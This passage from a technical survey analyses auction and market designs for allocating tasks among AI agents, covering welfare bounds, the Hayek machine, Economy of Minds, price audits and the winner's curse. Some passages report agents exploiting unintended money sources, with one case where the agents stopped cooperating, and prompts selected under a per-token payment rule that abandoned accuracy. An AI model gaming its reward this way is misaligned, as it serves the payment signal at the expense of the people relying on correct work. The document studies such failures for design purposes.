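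The assessor also makes it hard to tell what the auction contributes. In the News Market, the assessor's instructions contain most of the plan. They tell it to score the sales agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are there, and to score the agents that can find missing facts 8 to 10. The experiments did not include the obvious comparison, which is to give each step to the agent with the highest score, without any bidding. The PPO market had the same assessor and reached only 40%, so poor bidding can lead to poor results even when the scores are good. This doesn't establish whether good bidding does better than the scores alone.

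The platform could cut this cost by using the expensive assessor only when it might change the decision. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) work out when a check is worth its cost. Suppose the best agent found so far is worth 0.60, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.90 or 0.30. Checking the other agent costs 0.05. Half the time the check reveals an improvement of 0.30, so the average gain is 0.15 and the platform should pay for the check. If the best agent so far were worth more than 0.80, the average gain would be less than 0.05 and the check would not be worth its cost.

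In their tests, a central router that followed this rule chose about as well as one that checked every agent, while making far fewer checks. The estimates that needed less computation came from similar past prompts. For mathematics, those that needed more computation came from a model that read the first 20 tokens of an agent's working.

Fisch and colleagues also let bidders decide whether to pay for a better estimate. This improved the allocation when the competing estimates were accurate, but when they were noisy, it could help the better-informed bidder at the expense of the others.

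### How much welfare shading can lose

In an isolated auction, shading reduces welfare only when a better agent shades more than a worse one and loses to it.

When the winner pays its own bid and the bidders are equally matched, the task goes to the bidder that values it most. Suppose two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bids half its valuation. A bidder with valuation v that bids b, where b is at most 0.5, wins with probability 2b and earns (v − b) × 2b on average. This is highest at b = v/2, so neither bidder has a reason to change. Because both bid the same fraction, the one with the higher valuation always wins. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives the general result for n such bidders, who each bid (n − 1)/n of their valuation. With five bidders, each bids 80% of its valuation, and with ten, each bids 90%.

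If the stronger bidder's valuation ranges from 0 to 2 while the weaker one's still ranges from 0 to 1, the weaker bidder faces tougher competition, so it bids closer to its valuation. With the formulas that Roughgarden and colleagues quote, a weaker bidder with a valuation of 0.9 bids 0.55, and a stronger bidder with a valuation of 1.2 bids 0.49. The weaker bidder wins, and the group gets 0.3 less value than if the stronger bidder had won.

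The price of anarchy measures the worst such loss. It is the lowest possible ratio of average welfare at an equilibrium to the best average welfare, and a short argument shows that it is at least one half. Let v be the highest valuation and p the winning bid. If the bidder with valuation v had bid v/2 and won, it would have earned v/2. If it had bid v/2 and lost, it would have earned nothing, but p must have been at least v/2. In both cases it would have earned at least v/2 − p.

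At an equilibrium, its average profit is at least v/2 − p, and no other bidder loses money on average. Welfare is the sum of the bidders' profits and the price, so average welfare is at least (v/2 − p) + p = v/2.

Replacing v/2 with a carefully chosen random bid raises the floor to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, however the bidders' valuations are related. Jin and Lu (2022) prove in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* that the floor is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, when the valuations are independent, and that no higher floor is possible in that case. Their worst case has one bidder who always values the item at 1 and many weak bidders who individually rarely affect the outcome but together win too often.

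### When rivals are nearly as good

Trivedi and colleagues argue that markets for AI agents should do better than these floors, because companies often sell cheaper models that perform almost as well as the best ones. They call this a competitive floor. If at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the expected top valuation, welfare is at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best possible. With α at one half, this is 0.632 + 0.184, or about 82%.

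The reason is that two such bidders force the price up. Suppose both value a task at 5 or more, and the winning bid is sometimes as low as 3. Either could win in those cases by bidding 3.10. They cannot both already be winning all of them, so at least one would gain by raising its bid. The same reasoning applies to any winning bid below 5, so at an equilibrium the price is never below 5. If the expected top valuation is 10, the group is sure of 5 plus at least 63% of the remaining 5, for a total of at least about 8.2.

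In practice, a rival may be good at most tasks but useless at a few. Bidders who know this will shade more, since they may face no competition. With m rivals that all reach the floor except in a fraction ε of cases, the bound becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α × max(0, 1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) × (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m)

S is the penalty for unreliable competition. Suppose m models each reach 90% of the expected top valuation 90% of the time. With two such models, the guarantee is 63%, no better than the general floor. It rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen, so several dependable rivals help more than one close one.

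### Simulated auctions with 110 models

Trivedi and colleagues tested the theory on EmbedLLM, a public collection of many language models' answers to more than 30,000 prompts. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its record on the 16 most similar prompts, then subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. A program searched for bidding strategies under which no model could gain much by changing its own strategy. Each model knew its own valuation and the general type of prompt, but not its rivals' valuations.

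| Method | Share of best possible welfare | Same, on the method's worst type of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, unfavourable equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each type of prompt | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |

The theory guaranteed 79.9% for this market, so the actual loss was much smaller than the worst case.

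The comparison with the simpler methods favors the auction because each bidder knew its valuation for the specific prompt, while the rule that picked the best model for each type used only the type. A central router could have used the same public records that those valuations came from, and a router with all of them would reach 100% by definition. The simulation is good evidence that strategic bidding loses little welfare, but it did not test whether agents know more than a router.

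Smaller markets show when shading becomes a problem. Each of these groups has four models, and the best achievable welfare is almost the same in all of them:

| Group | Runner-up's valuation below the best | Average shading by the winner | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| One strong general model, three weak specialists | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |
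| Two general models, two weak specialists | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |

Replacing one specialist with a second general model cut the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%. These losses are for the unfavourable equilibria, so typical losses should be smaller.

The price can be low even when the welfare loss is small. In the second group, the winner bid about a fifth below its value, while the group lost only 1.2% of its welfare. That is a good result for an isolated prompt, but in a chain the winning bid is the previous agent's income, which would be about a fifth short at every step. Trivedi and colleagues analyse single auctions, so their bounds are of little help in judging whether a long chain survives.

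The bounds also assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning may do much worse, as the PPO agents in the News Market probably did. The simulations also gave every model its exact valuation, which the models in MarketBench did not have.

### Adding the platform's own model

A platform can create competition by entering a model of its own. In the version that Trivedi and colleagues analyse, the platform announces what its model's answer to each prompt is worth and bids exactly that amount. The bid works as a reserve price, because nobody can win for less. The guarantee has the same form as before:

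(1 − 1/e) + (1/e) × (platform model's average value ÷ average top value)

If the platform's model is worth 60% of the top value on average, the floor rises from 63% to about 85%. The model only has to reach that 60% on average, whereas the simplest competitive-floor result requires a rival that is good enough every time.

In simulated markets with the strongest model and five random rivals, welfare was already about 98%, and adding a weak or average platform model changed little. Adding one from the top half of the ranking raised welfare in the worst cases from 94% to 96%. Supermarkets use their own brands in a similar way. *Marketplace Operators Can Induce Competitive Pricing* (2025) shows that a shopping platform may do best by buying stock it knows it will never sell, because the stock alone forces an independent seller to price competitively. The platform exerts no pressure if it sets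 its own price too high.

The platform can also use past results for each type of prompt to exclude weak models. This helped slightly as long as the cutoff was no higher than about 60% of the leader's value. Higher cutoffs excluded models that were the best choice for some prompts. When only the leader could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

Nobody has yet tried a platform-owned competitor in a chain of auctions, where it might be more useful. Suppose the platform in the translation market had its own Spanish-English translator that valued the job at $0.80 and bid that amount. The only independent buyer would have to bid slightly more to win, and the French-Spanish translator would receive that money. The platform would pay no subsidy and would seldom have to translate anything.

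This depends on the platform bidding its model's real value. If it bids $0.95 to push prices up, it will outbid an independent translator that values the job at $0.88 and have to do the work itself at a loss.

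## Deciding which agents stay in the market

When a platform excludes weak models with a cutoff, as in Trivedi and colleagues' simulations, its designer has to choose the cutoff. A market can avoid that choice by letting agents keep their earnings and removing those that run out of money. The designer then has to make sure that agents can earn money only by helping the group.

### Selection by wealth

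When a market auctions each step of a job, an agent's wealth changes with every turn it buys and sells. Many designs also charge rent, a regular fee that every agent pays whether or not it has worked. An agent that can't pay goes bankrupt and leaves. To replace it, the program running the market usually copies a successful agent, makes a small change to the copy and gives it some starting money.

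Suppose agents start with 10 and pay rent of 0.5 per job. An agent that buys one turn per job for 5 and sells the result for 6 gains 0.5 per job and survives. One that sells it for 4 loses 1.5 per job and goes bankrupt during the seventh job. One that never wins a turn lasts 20 jobs. The agents don't have to learn, because removing one that bids too much corrects the price much as lowering its bid would. Selection is therefore useful when agents are hard to train individually, such as short programs or language models with fixed weights.

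Rent can also remove useful agents. An agent with a skill that only one job in 50 needs, and that earns 5 each time, averages 0.1 per job and can't pay rent of 0.5. Competition makes this worse. If two clones bid against each other until neither profits, both lose money once they owe rent. When one leaves, the other can pay less for its turns.

### The Hayek machine

Holland's payments penalize a rule whose successors fail, but a rule whose action did harm can still profit if it is active when a reward arrives, because the rules active at that moment usually share the reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 design conserved money, but as Kwee and colleagues point out, its agents could still take money from one another and use it for a while without contributing anything.

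Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine to close these gaps. The first version, which *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* introduced in 1996, could solve large puzzles only if it received rewards for partial progress. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a later version that needed a reward only at the end. Each agent is a small program with its own wealth, and the market works as follows:

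1. Each agent simulates its program on the current state and calculates a number, which serves as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade.
3. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the copy's starting capital and receives about a tenth of the copy's profits.
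4. Every agent pays a tiny tax on each instruction it runs. It leaves if its wealth falls below its starting capital, and its creator gets whatever money remains.

Under these rules, everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and each payment goes in full to another agent. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these conditions a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole group earns. Suppose the best existing agent can turn the current state into one that sells for 6, and therefore bids 6. A newcomer has to bid more than 6 to win, so it profits only if its result sells for more than its bid. The next buyer will pay more only if it can earn more, and so on until the final reward. This reasoning fails if an agent accepts bad trades, but such an agent loses money and eventually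 disappears.

They also tested what happens without the rules. When new agents brought in money from outside, or a bug let agents create it, the agents learned to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a high tax drained money too quickly, the population was reduced to essentially random programs. In another version, the only change was that the market drew the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, and the agents never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks.

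In these puzzles, the agents have to copy one stack of coloured blocks onto a second stack, moving one block at a time and using two other stacks as workspace. They receive a reward only if an agent declares the job finished and the copy is correct. Training began with one-block puzzles and moved on to larger ones as the agents improved. The machine learned to solve puzzles of 100 blocks almost every time, and in its best run it solved nearly 90% of those with 200. A neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning method solved puzzles of only up to 8 blocks, on an easier version of the task.

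Both methods had a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are already in place. Without it, the neural network solved puzzles of only 4 blocks, while the Hayek machine reached about 50 using an approximation it found itself. A change to its programming language let the machine discover the exact function, but this ran so slowly that after a week of computing the machine reliably solved only 20-block puzzles. The hand-written function therefore accounts for much of the 200-block result, though the machine was well ahead of the neural network with or without it.

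Nobody assigned roles to the thousand or so agents. A few learned to clear wrong blocks off the copy, most to add correct ones, and others to declare the job finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the agent that could add the most usually won. Hundreds of agents might act in sequence before any reward arrived.

Progress was slower on Rubik's Cube. In one run, the agents solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30, then stopped improving. The next improvement needed a longer piece of new code than random mutation was likely to find, and selection can't help if nothing produces better agents. Baum and Durdanovic tried paying some agents a share of the profits to create others. After a week, this did 30% to 50% better than creating agents by random mutation within the same design, but the extra computing cancelled the gain over their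 simpler system.

### Memory, and who ends up rich

In the maze that Kwee and colleagues used, two positions looked identical but needed opposite moves, and the agents solved this by setting the one-bit memory in advance. Before the first ambiguous position, an agent made sure the bit was 0 if the run had started on the left and 1 if it had started on the right. At the ambiguous positions, the agent that moved east matched only a 0 and the agent that moved west matched only a 1. The memory was part of the state for sale, so buyers paid for a correct setting just as they paid for a useful move.

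The surviving agents' bids were all equal, but their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. The group needed the poorest agent from both starting points, because it took the last step to the food. The richest worked only in runs that started on the left. Once every bid equals the reward, no agent makes a profit, so the differences in wealth probably arose earlier, before bids had settled at that value. Wealth can identify agents that keep losing money, but it is a poor way to rank the ones that remain.

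### Rules that earn well and act badly

An agent can be profitable on average while choosing wrongly in many of the situations it covers. Researchers found this problem in classifier systems, the rule-learning programs that grew out of Holland's work, where a rule's condition can ignore some details and so cover many situations.

Suppose two situations are equally common. Turning left earns 100 in the first and nothing in the second, where turning right earns 20. A rule that always turns left earns 50 on average, while a rule that turns right in the second situation earns 20. A program that ranks rules by earnings will favor the always-left rule even in the second situation, and copy it more often. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls such a rule a strong overgeneral and considers these rules the main weakness of ranking by earnings. They can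 arise when rewards differ between situations, which is normal in long jobs because states near the reward are usually worth more.

Stewart Wilson's XCS, from 1995, ranks rules by how accurately they predict their reward. The always-left rule predicts 50 and is wrong by 50 every time, while the right-turning rule predicts 20 and is exactly right. XCS is therefore more likely to keep and copy the right-turning rule, even though that rule earns less. XCS still uses the size of the predicted reward to choose actions, but that size no longer determines which rules survive.

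Selecting rules by how accurately they predict reward, as XCS does, can also favor the wrong rules. Kovacs shows that overgeneral rules can do well in XCS if rewards vary much more in some situations than in others. A correct rule with unpredictable rewards may look less accurate than a worse rule with steady rewards.

The earnings problem can also occur in a market where each agent makes the same bid in every situation. If the always-left agent bids 40, it gains 60 in the first situation and loses 40 in the second, for an average profit of 10. The right-turning agent can't afford to bid more than 20, so it never gets a turn. This continues until another agent specialises in the first situation, where it can bid up to 100. The always-left agent then wins only in the second situation, where it loses 40 each time, and goes bankrupt. The Hayek machine reduces this problem because its agents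 calculate a new bid for each state.

### Economy of Minds

In June 2026, Qi and colleagues applied selection by wealth to language models in Economy of Minds. All the agents use the same model, which never changes. Each agent has its own wealth, a fixed bid, a prompt for deciding whether to wake up, and another prompt with instructions for what to do.

At each step, every agent looks at the work so far and decides whether to wake. The highest bidder among those awake acts, and payments follow the same rule as in the Hayek machine. The last agent to act collects the job's reward. If an agent goes bankrupt during training, the program removes it, restores the other agents' wealth to what it was before the job and runs the job again. The program also charges agents rent every few jobs.

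A language model creates new agents in two ways. For "exploitation", it makes a small change to the prompts of the richest agent. For "exploration", it rewrites the prompts of a failed or poor agent to correct that agent's mistakes.

The first time a newcomer wakes, the program permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid. The newcomer wins that auction, so every new agent gets at least one trial. Suppose the best existing agent bids 0.50 and a newcomer enters at 0.51 with starting wealth of 1. If its work sells for 0.60, it gains 0.09 each time and stays, and the next newcomer enters at 0.52. If its work sells for 0.30, it loses 0.21 each time and goes bankrupt on its fifth win. Prices can therefore rise towards the value of the work even though no agent changes its bid.

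Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within one newcomer's increment of that value. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable and that nearly ideal agents keep arriving. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice, because an agent's earnings depend on a changing population of buyers, and the Hayek machine stalled on Rubik's Cube for lack of better newcomers.

The newcomer rule also lets untested agents displace good ones. When Kwee and colleagues let new agents join the five hand-written rules in their block-stacking market, without any mutation, progress slowed sharply, probably because the newcomers always won. Qi and colleagues avoid this during testing by freezing the population.

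They also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed newcomer bids worked best. This fits the MarketBench results, where models estimated their own chances of success poorly.

### Results

| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, one unrestricted agent |
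| Finance questions, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, one unrestricted agent |
| Research-level science, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, agents that evolve by sharing experience |
| Cloudcast (cost of moving data between clouds), lower is better | 673 | 657 | 930, a program that evolves code |

The headline result on MATH is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% is the best run. The mean is 43.9%, 8 points below a single agent that uses the same model without restrictions. The rise from 15.9% is still a real improvement because the agents in the market could write only short passages, but it doesn't show that a market of restricted agents beats a single capable one.

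The finance test has only 20 questions, so each is worth 5 points and the mean lead over the single agent is one and a half questions. The best evidence comes from Cloudcast, where the average of three attempts was 28% cheaper than the comparison program, which used the same language model and ten times as many rounds. On a chip-design task that measured energy multiplied by running time (lower is better), the market scored 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent and 80.2 for a specialised method without a language model.

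Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the finance test:

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one question. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, or more than five questions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after success and failure. The tests don't show whether wealth is a better guide for this rewriting than a simpler record, such as the share of successful jobs each agent took part in.

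The MATH results were less sensitive to the size of rents and rewards. Raising rent tenfold, cutting rewards to a fifth, or quadrupling them lowered the mean by only 2 to 5 points, though the best run fell by 10 to 13.

In one run on the science questions, descendants of a single "executor" agent worked on nine of the eleven successful training jobs. As selection continued, its prompt grew from four general instructions to eight, including checks such as counting the equations against the unknowns and substituting the answer into the original equations. Separate "verifier" agents then woke less often in some jobs. One early success took ten steps, and a later one took three. Qi and colleagues note that they haven't shown that any particular line in the prompt produced a right answer.

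### Whether a generalist takes over

Qi and colleagues tested whether an agent that can do everything would win every auction and turn the market back into a single agent. On the finance questions, where each ordinary agent could use only one of four tools, they added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist's descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training jobs, but the group soon shrank back to one agent. The groups that specialised in company filings and web search each grew to between five and eight agents.

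They explain this by comparing the prompts. The specialists' prompts became more precise about mistakes that are easy to make with their own tools, such as taking a figure from the wrong financial year, while the generalist's prompt accumulated warnings about everything.

This is encouraging, but the test covered one task and 30 training jobs. The number of agents is also an indirect measure of control, since one generalist could win many auctions without multiplying. Qi and colleagues do say the specialists often won. A single unrestricted agent did worse than the full market on these questions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the generalist were clearly better than the specialists.

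### Signs that wealth rewards the wrong thing

The designer can start by checking the agents' total wealth. In a market that conserves money, only outside rewards should increase it, and only rent and taxes should reduce it. If wealth grows while the group solves no more jobs than before, the agents have probably found another source of money.

An agent can look more useful than it is when newcomers overpay it. Economy of Minds gives each newcomer starting money, and its published procedure doesn't deduct this from a parent. If a newcomer pays 0.51 for a turn worth 0.30, some of its starting money goes to the previous winner. The designer can check for this by measuring how much of each agent's income came from buyers that later went bankrupt.

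Comparing bids in successful and failed jobs is also informative. If bids are just as high in the failed jobs, agents are being paid for work that does not help complete the job. When the Hayek machine solved one sliding-car puzzle, the five winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. In puzzles that the agents failed to solve, bids stayed low.

An agent's average profit can hide that it is overgeneral, so the designer should also look at profit by type of situation. The always-left agent's average profit of 10 looks healthy, but the agent gains 60 in some situations and loses 40 in others.

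A useful agent can also go bankrupt because of the payment rule. Baum and Durdanovic note that a sequence of agents is stable only if, on average, each is followed by a higher bidder. Suppose a verifier that always bids 0.6 checks the work of an executor that always bids 0.5. Whenever the verifier finds a mistake and the executor has to repair it, the verifier pays 0.6 and receives 0.5, so it loses 0.1. The designer can detect this problem by rerunning a sample of jobs without the verifier. If the group does worse, it needs the verifier's work, and the payment rule should change before the verifier goes bankrupt.

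## Testing whether prices reflect value to the group

A designer can test a price by rerunning jobs without the task, agent or resource it applies to and measuring how much the group loses. For example, rerunning jobs without the verifier shows what its work was worth. The price is informative if it matches that loss. A market can divide current work well even at inaccurate prices, but using those prices to decide which agents to train or what equipment to buy will lead to bad choices.

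### The audit

The audit starts by removing one item and rerunning the market on the same jobs. The designer measures the result in finished work, such as deliveries made or correct answers, because the audit tests the bids. The market needs several runs with and without the item, since chance alone can change the result, as in MarketBench's live test.

Next, the designer compares the loss with the price. As with the charging slots, the price should fall between the group's gain from one more unit and its loss from one fewer. For agents A, B and C and their three tasks, the figures are:

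| Task | Gain from a second copy | Lowest supporting price | Price in Bertsekas's auction | Loss without the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

All the prices fall inside their ranges. An agent's profit is the figure to compare with the welfare the group would lose without that agent. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, A pays 2 for a task it values at 9, so its profit is 7. Without A, the group's welfare would also fall by 7, from 19 to 12.

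*Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) gives an example in which prices fail this comparison. An auctioneer sells two items in successive second-price auctions. Bidder 1 values each item at 5, and bidder 2 wants only one, which it values at 4. If bidder 1 buys both, it pays 4 for each and earns 2. If it lets bidder 2 take the first, it gets the second for nothing and earns 5. The second item's price is then zero, although the group would lose 4 without it.

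The designer then checks whether ranking the items by price gives the same order as ranking them by loss. If every winner bids 80% of its valuation, the prices are too low but the order is right, so someone using them to decide which kind of task should get another agent would still choose correctly.

Finally, the designer changes supply or demand and checks which way the prices move. Adding a second copy of task 1, for instance, should lower that task's lowest supporting price from 3 to 1. If the tasks are complementary and no supporting prices exist, no set of prices can pass the audit. In problems small enough to solve exactly, the designer can also compare learned bids with Q-values, as Chang and colleagues did.

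Removing agents one at a time can misstate the value of agents that depend on one another. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, gave two language-model agents one clue each about a hidden bit. One agent saw a coin toss, and the other saw the bit, reversed if the coin came up one way. Neither clue is useful alone, but an instance of the model that saw both recovered 90% of the information in the bit. Removing either agent would destroy the value of both, so removing them separately would count that value twice. Clones would be undervalued, because removing either one does no harm while removing both may stop the work. The designer therefore has to remove some agents in pairs.

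The audit also needs a baseline without trade. *Diagon* (2026), a test market where AI agents buy and sell work, includes a condition in which agents do their own work. Other conditions change only one feature of the market, for example by telling agents which model family they are trading with or by replacing agents faster.

### A cost that falls outside the auction

Some auctions fail the audit even though everyone bids honestly and the auctioneer makes no mistakes. Suppose two robots bid for a delivery in a second-price auction. The first would gain 5 from it but block an aisle, which would reduce the payoff of a third robot that isn't bidding by 4. The second would gain 3 and block nobody. The first robot wins, pays 3 and earns 2, while the group gains only 5 − 4 = 1. The price is three times what the group would lose without the delivery, and removing the winner would raise the group's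 gain from 1 to 3.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes inspecting winners afterwards and charging them for the harm they did, or paying them for any benefit to others. If the first robot expects a charge of 4, the delivery is worth only 1 to it, so it bids 1. The second robot wins with its bid of 3 and pays 1. Parker and colleagues prove that if the charges are exact, each agent's best bid in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction equals its whole contribution to welfare, and the auction picks the best allocation.

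This remedy requires measuring the harm, and poor measurement can make things worse. In one example, a beneficial bidder values an item at 1 and benefits others by 1, while a harmful bidder values it at 2 and harms others by 3. The auctioneer inspects 10% of winners, and its crude inspections penalise the harmful bidder 50% of the time and the beneficial one 40%. Keeping the harmful bidder out takes a penalty above 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 40. The beneficial bidder drops out at 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4) = 25, so any penalty that removes the harmful bidder also removes the beneficial one.

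The owner of a whole team can skip the inspections and subtract the harm from each agent's reward in training, but still has to estimate the harm. Ignoring it is risky in a market that also selects agents by wealth. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of twenty language-model agents solving arithmetic problems, where mutated copies of successful agents' prompts replaced bankrupt ones. Agents were right 94% of the time in a market that rewarded accuracy, but only 10% of the time in one that charged for each token and paid nothing for accuracy. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule, so the change came entirely from which prompts survived.

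### A good agent with little money

Suppose one agent would gain 8 from a task but has only 2 to spend, while a rival would gain 3 and has 10 to spend. The first agent can bid no more than 2, so the rival wins at a price of 2 and the group gains 3 instead of 8.

The basic audit would miss this problem because removing the task would lower the group's welfare by 3, which is close to the price. The designer can detect it by adding a second copy, since both agents then get one and welfare rises by 8. When adding a copy would raise welfare by more than removing one would lower it, either the tasks are complementary or the market is giving them to the wrong agents. The blocked aisle shows the same pattern, as a second delivery would raise welfare by 3 and losing the only one would lower it by 1.

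*Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) describes almost this case and notes that most online advertising markets would pick the bidder with the medium value and medium budget. Auction theorists have largely responded by changing how they measure welfare. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) introduced liquid welfare, which counts each agent's value only up to its budget. By this measure the first agent is worth 2 and the rival 3, so the auction picked the right agent. The paper describes two auctions that always achieve at least half the best liquid welfare, and proves that no truthful auction can guarantee more than three quarters. With ordinary welfare, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of bidders.

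Liquid welfare is a sensible measure when the agents have separate owners spending real money, since it equals what a seller could collect from non-strategic bidders. It is a poor measure for a team whose budgets are only bookkeeping, because that team really does lose 5. The earlier price-of-anarchy floors also give little assurance here, because most such results for simple auctions assume bidders without budget limits, according to *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026).

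A single owner can lend the first agent the money. With a little over 1 in credit, the agent outbids its rival, pays 3 and repays the loan from its gain of 8. The lender then carries the risk of bad estimates, because an agent that wrongly expects to gain 8 can borrow too. *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2014) notes that advertisers set budgets partly to control risk. Credit removes that protection and also weakens selection by wealth, much as outside money did in the Hayek machine.

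### Many guesses at the same value

Sometimes a task is worth the same to every agent, but none of them knows how much. Suppose a task is worth 10, and four agents estimate its value at 7, 9, 11 and 13. The estimates are right on average, but if each agent bids its estimate, the most optimistic one wins. In a second-price auction it pays 11 and loses 1. If it pays its own bid of 13, it loses 3.

When a task has the same uncertain value whichever agent wins it, the winner tends to be an agent that overestimated that value, a problem called the winner's curse. Chen and Nguyen (2026) explain in *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* that winning reveals that the other bidders had less optimistic information, so the winner should lower its estimate. More bidders make the problem worse. If each agent's error is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5,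 the highest of four estimates is 3 too high on average, and the highest of nine is 4 too high. If agents don't correct for this, an audit would find that the price rises above the task's value as bidders join.

All the agents would do the job equally well, so it doesn't matter to the group which one gets it. The group loses when the market assigns a job that nobody should do. For example, if the job's true net value is −1 but one agent estimates it at 2, the market will still assign it.

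Language models can win auctions by bidding more than the item is worth. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports first-price auctions in which the winner lost 2.54 on average with four bidders, 4.40 with five, 5.46 with six and 5.55 with seven.

Experience only partly corrects naive bidding. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a 1997 experiment by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4 and bid on an item worth the sum. A naive bidder adds 2.5, the average of the other bidder's possible numbers, to their own number. If the numbers are 2 and 1.5, the naive bids are 4.5 and 4, and the winner pays 4 for an item worth 3.5. Bidding twice one's own number avoids this, because the winner then pays twice the lower number, which is never more than the sum. Experienced bidders bid about 1.34 times their number plus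 1.99, and that multiplier is only about a third of the way from the naive 1 to the correct 2. Inexperienced bidders made the mistake more often.

Reinforcement learners may correct better for overbidding, because an agent that learns only from the tasks it wins is already averaging over cases in which it was the most optimistic bidder. But a correction learned against three rivals will be too small when there are eight.

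Bidders can also subtract an allowance from their estimates, which would be 3 in the example with four agents. To set it, they have to know the number of rivals and the typical size of the errors, and too large an allowance makes them turn down good tasks. Sometimes they need no allowance. Chen and Nguyen describe auctions where the bidders want different things from the item, so a rival's low bid is no evidence that the item is worth less to anyone else, and winning can even be good news. The same may be true of agents with different skills.

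Alternatively, the auctioneer can average all the estimates, which gives exactly 10 here. This works well in a team, but separate owners have less reason to report carefully when their estimate mostly affects what somebody else pays.

Moving the estimates to a central router doesn't remove the problem, since the router also picks the highest of many uncertain numbers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts past results almost perfectly, but the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. Testing the model on separate data doesn't reveal this error, because the best-ranked option lies where the model is wrong.

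### The Fruit Market

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the last step of the audit, changing supply and demand, to agents that had to learn to trade on their own. Their environment, Fruit Market, is a grid with apple and banana trees where ten players act for 1,000 steps. Half are Apple Farmers, who always succeed in picking apples but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Players lose 0.25 reward for each tile they move, and a player who goes 30 steps without eating starts losing 1 per step.

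The world has no money, so the price of an apple is the number of bananas it trades for. A player advertises an offer, such as two apples for one banana, with up to three of each fruit. When two players within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the program swaps the goods, giving priority to generous offers.

Sixteen agents with separate neural networks each learned from their own rewards for about 800 million steps. They specialised, selling most of what they picked and eating what they bought. They settled on trading three apples for three bananas when the two kinds of tree were equally common, and three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. The rewards did not force these prices, since trading at any available price would have been better than eating their own fruit.

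Johanson and colleagues then varied the number of trees and the reward for apples from a fifth of the usual level to five times that level, and trained a new population each time.

| Change | Price of apples | Apples produced |
|---|---|---|
| More apple trees | Fell, as predicted | Rose, as predicted |
| More banana trees | Rose, as predicted | Rose slightly, as predicted |
| Different reward for apples, all players | Changed consistently | Hardly changed |
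| Higher reward for apples, Banana Farmers only | Did not change | Did not change |
| Lower reward for apples, Banana Farmers only | Fell | Did not change |

The fourth row shows the worst failure. An apple was worth five times as much to its main buyers, but its price did not change. Johanson and colleagues had expected the Banana Farmers to outbid one another by offering two bananas for an apple.

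The buyers may have had nothing more to offer. On a related map, Banana Farmers in the middle region sold about 192 of the 197 bananas they picked, although eating one would have earned them little. They were like the agent with a budget of 2, and the price reflected how many bananas they had more than how much they wanted apples.

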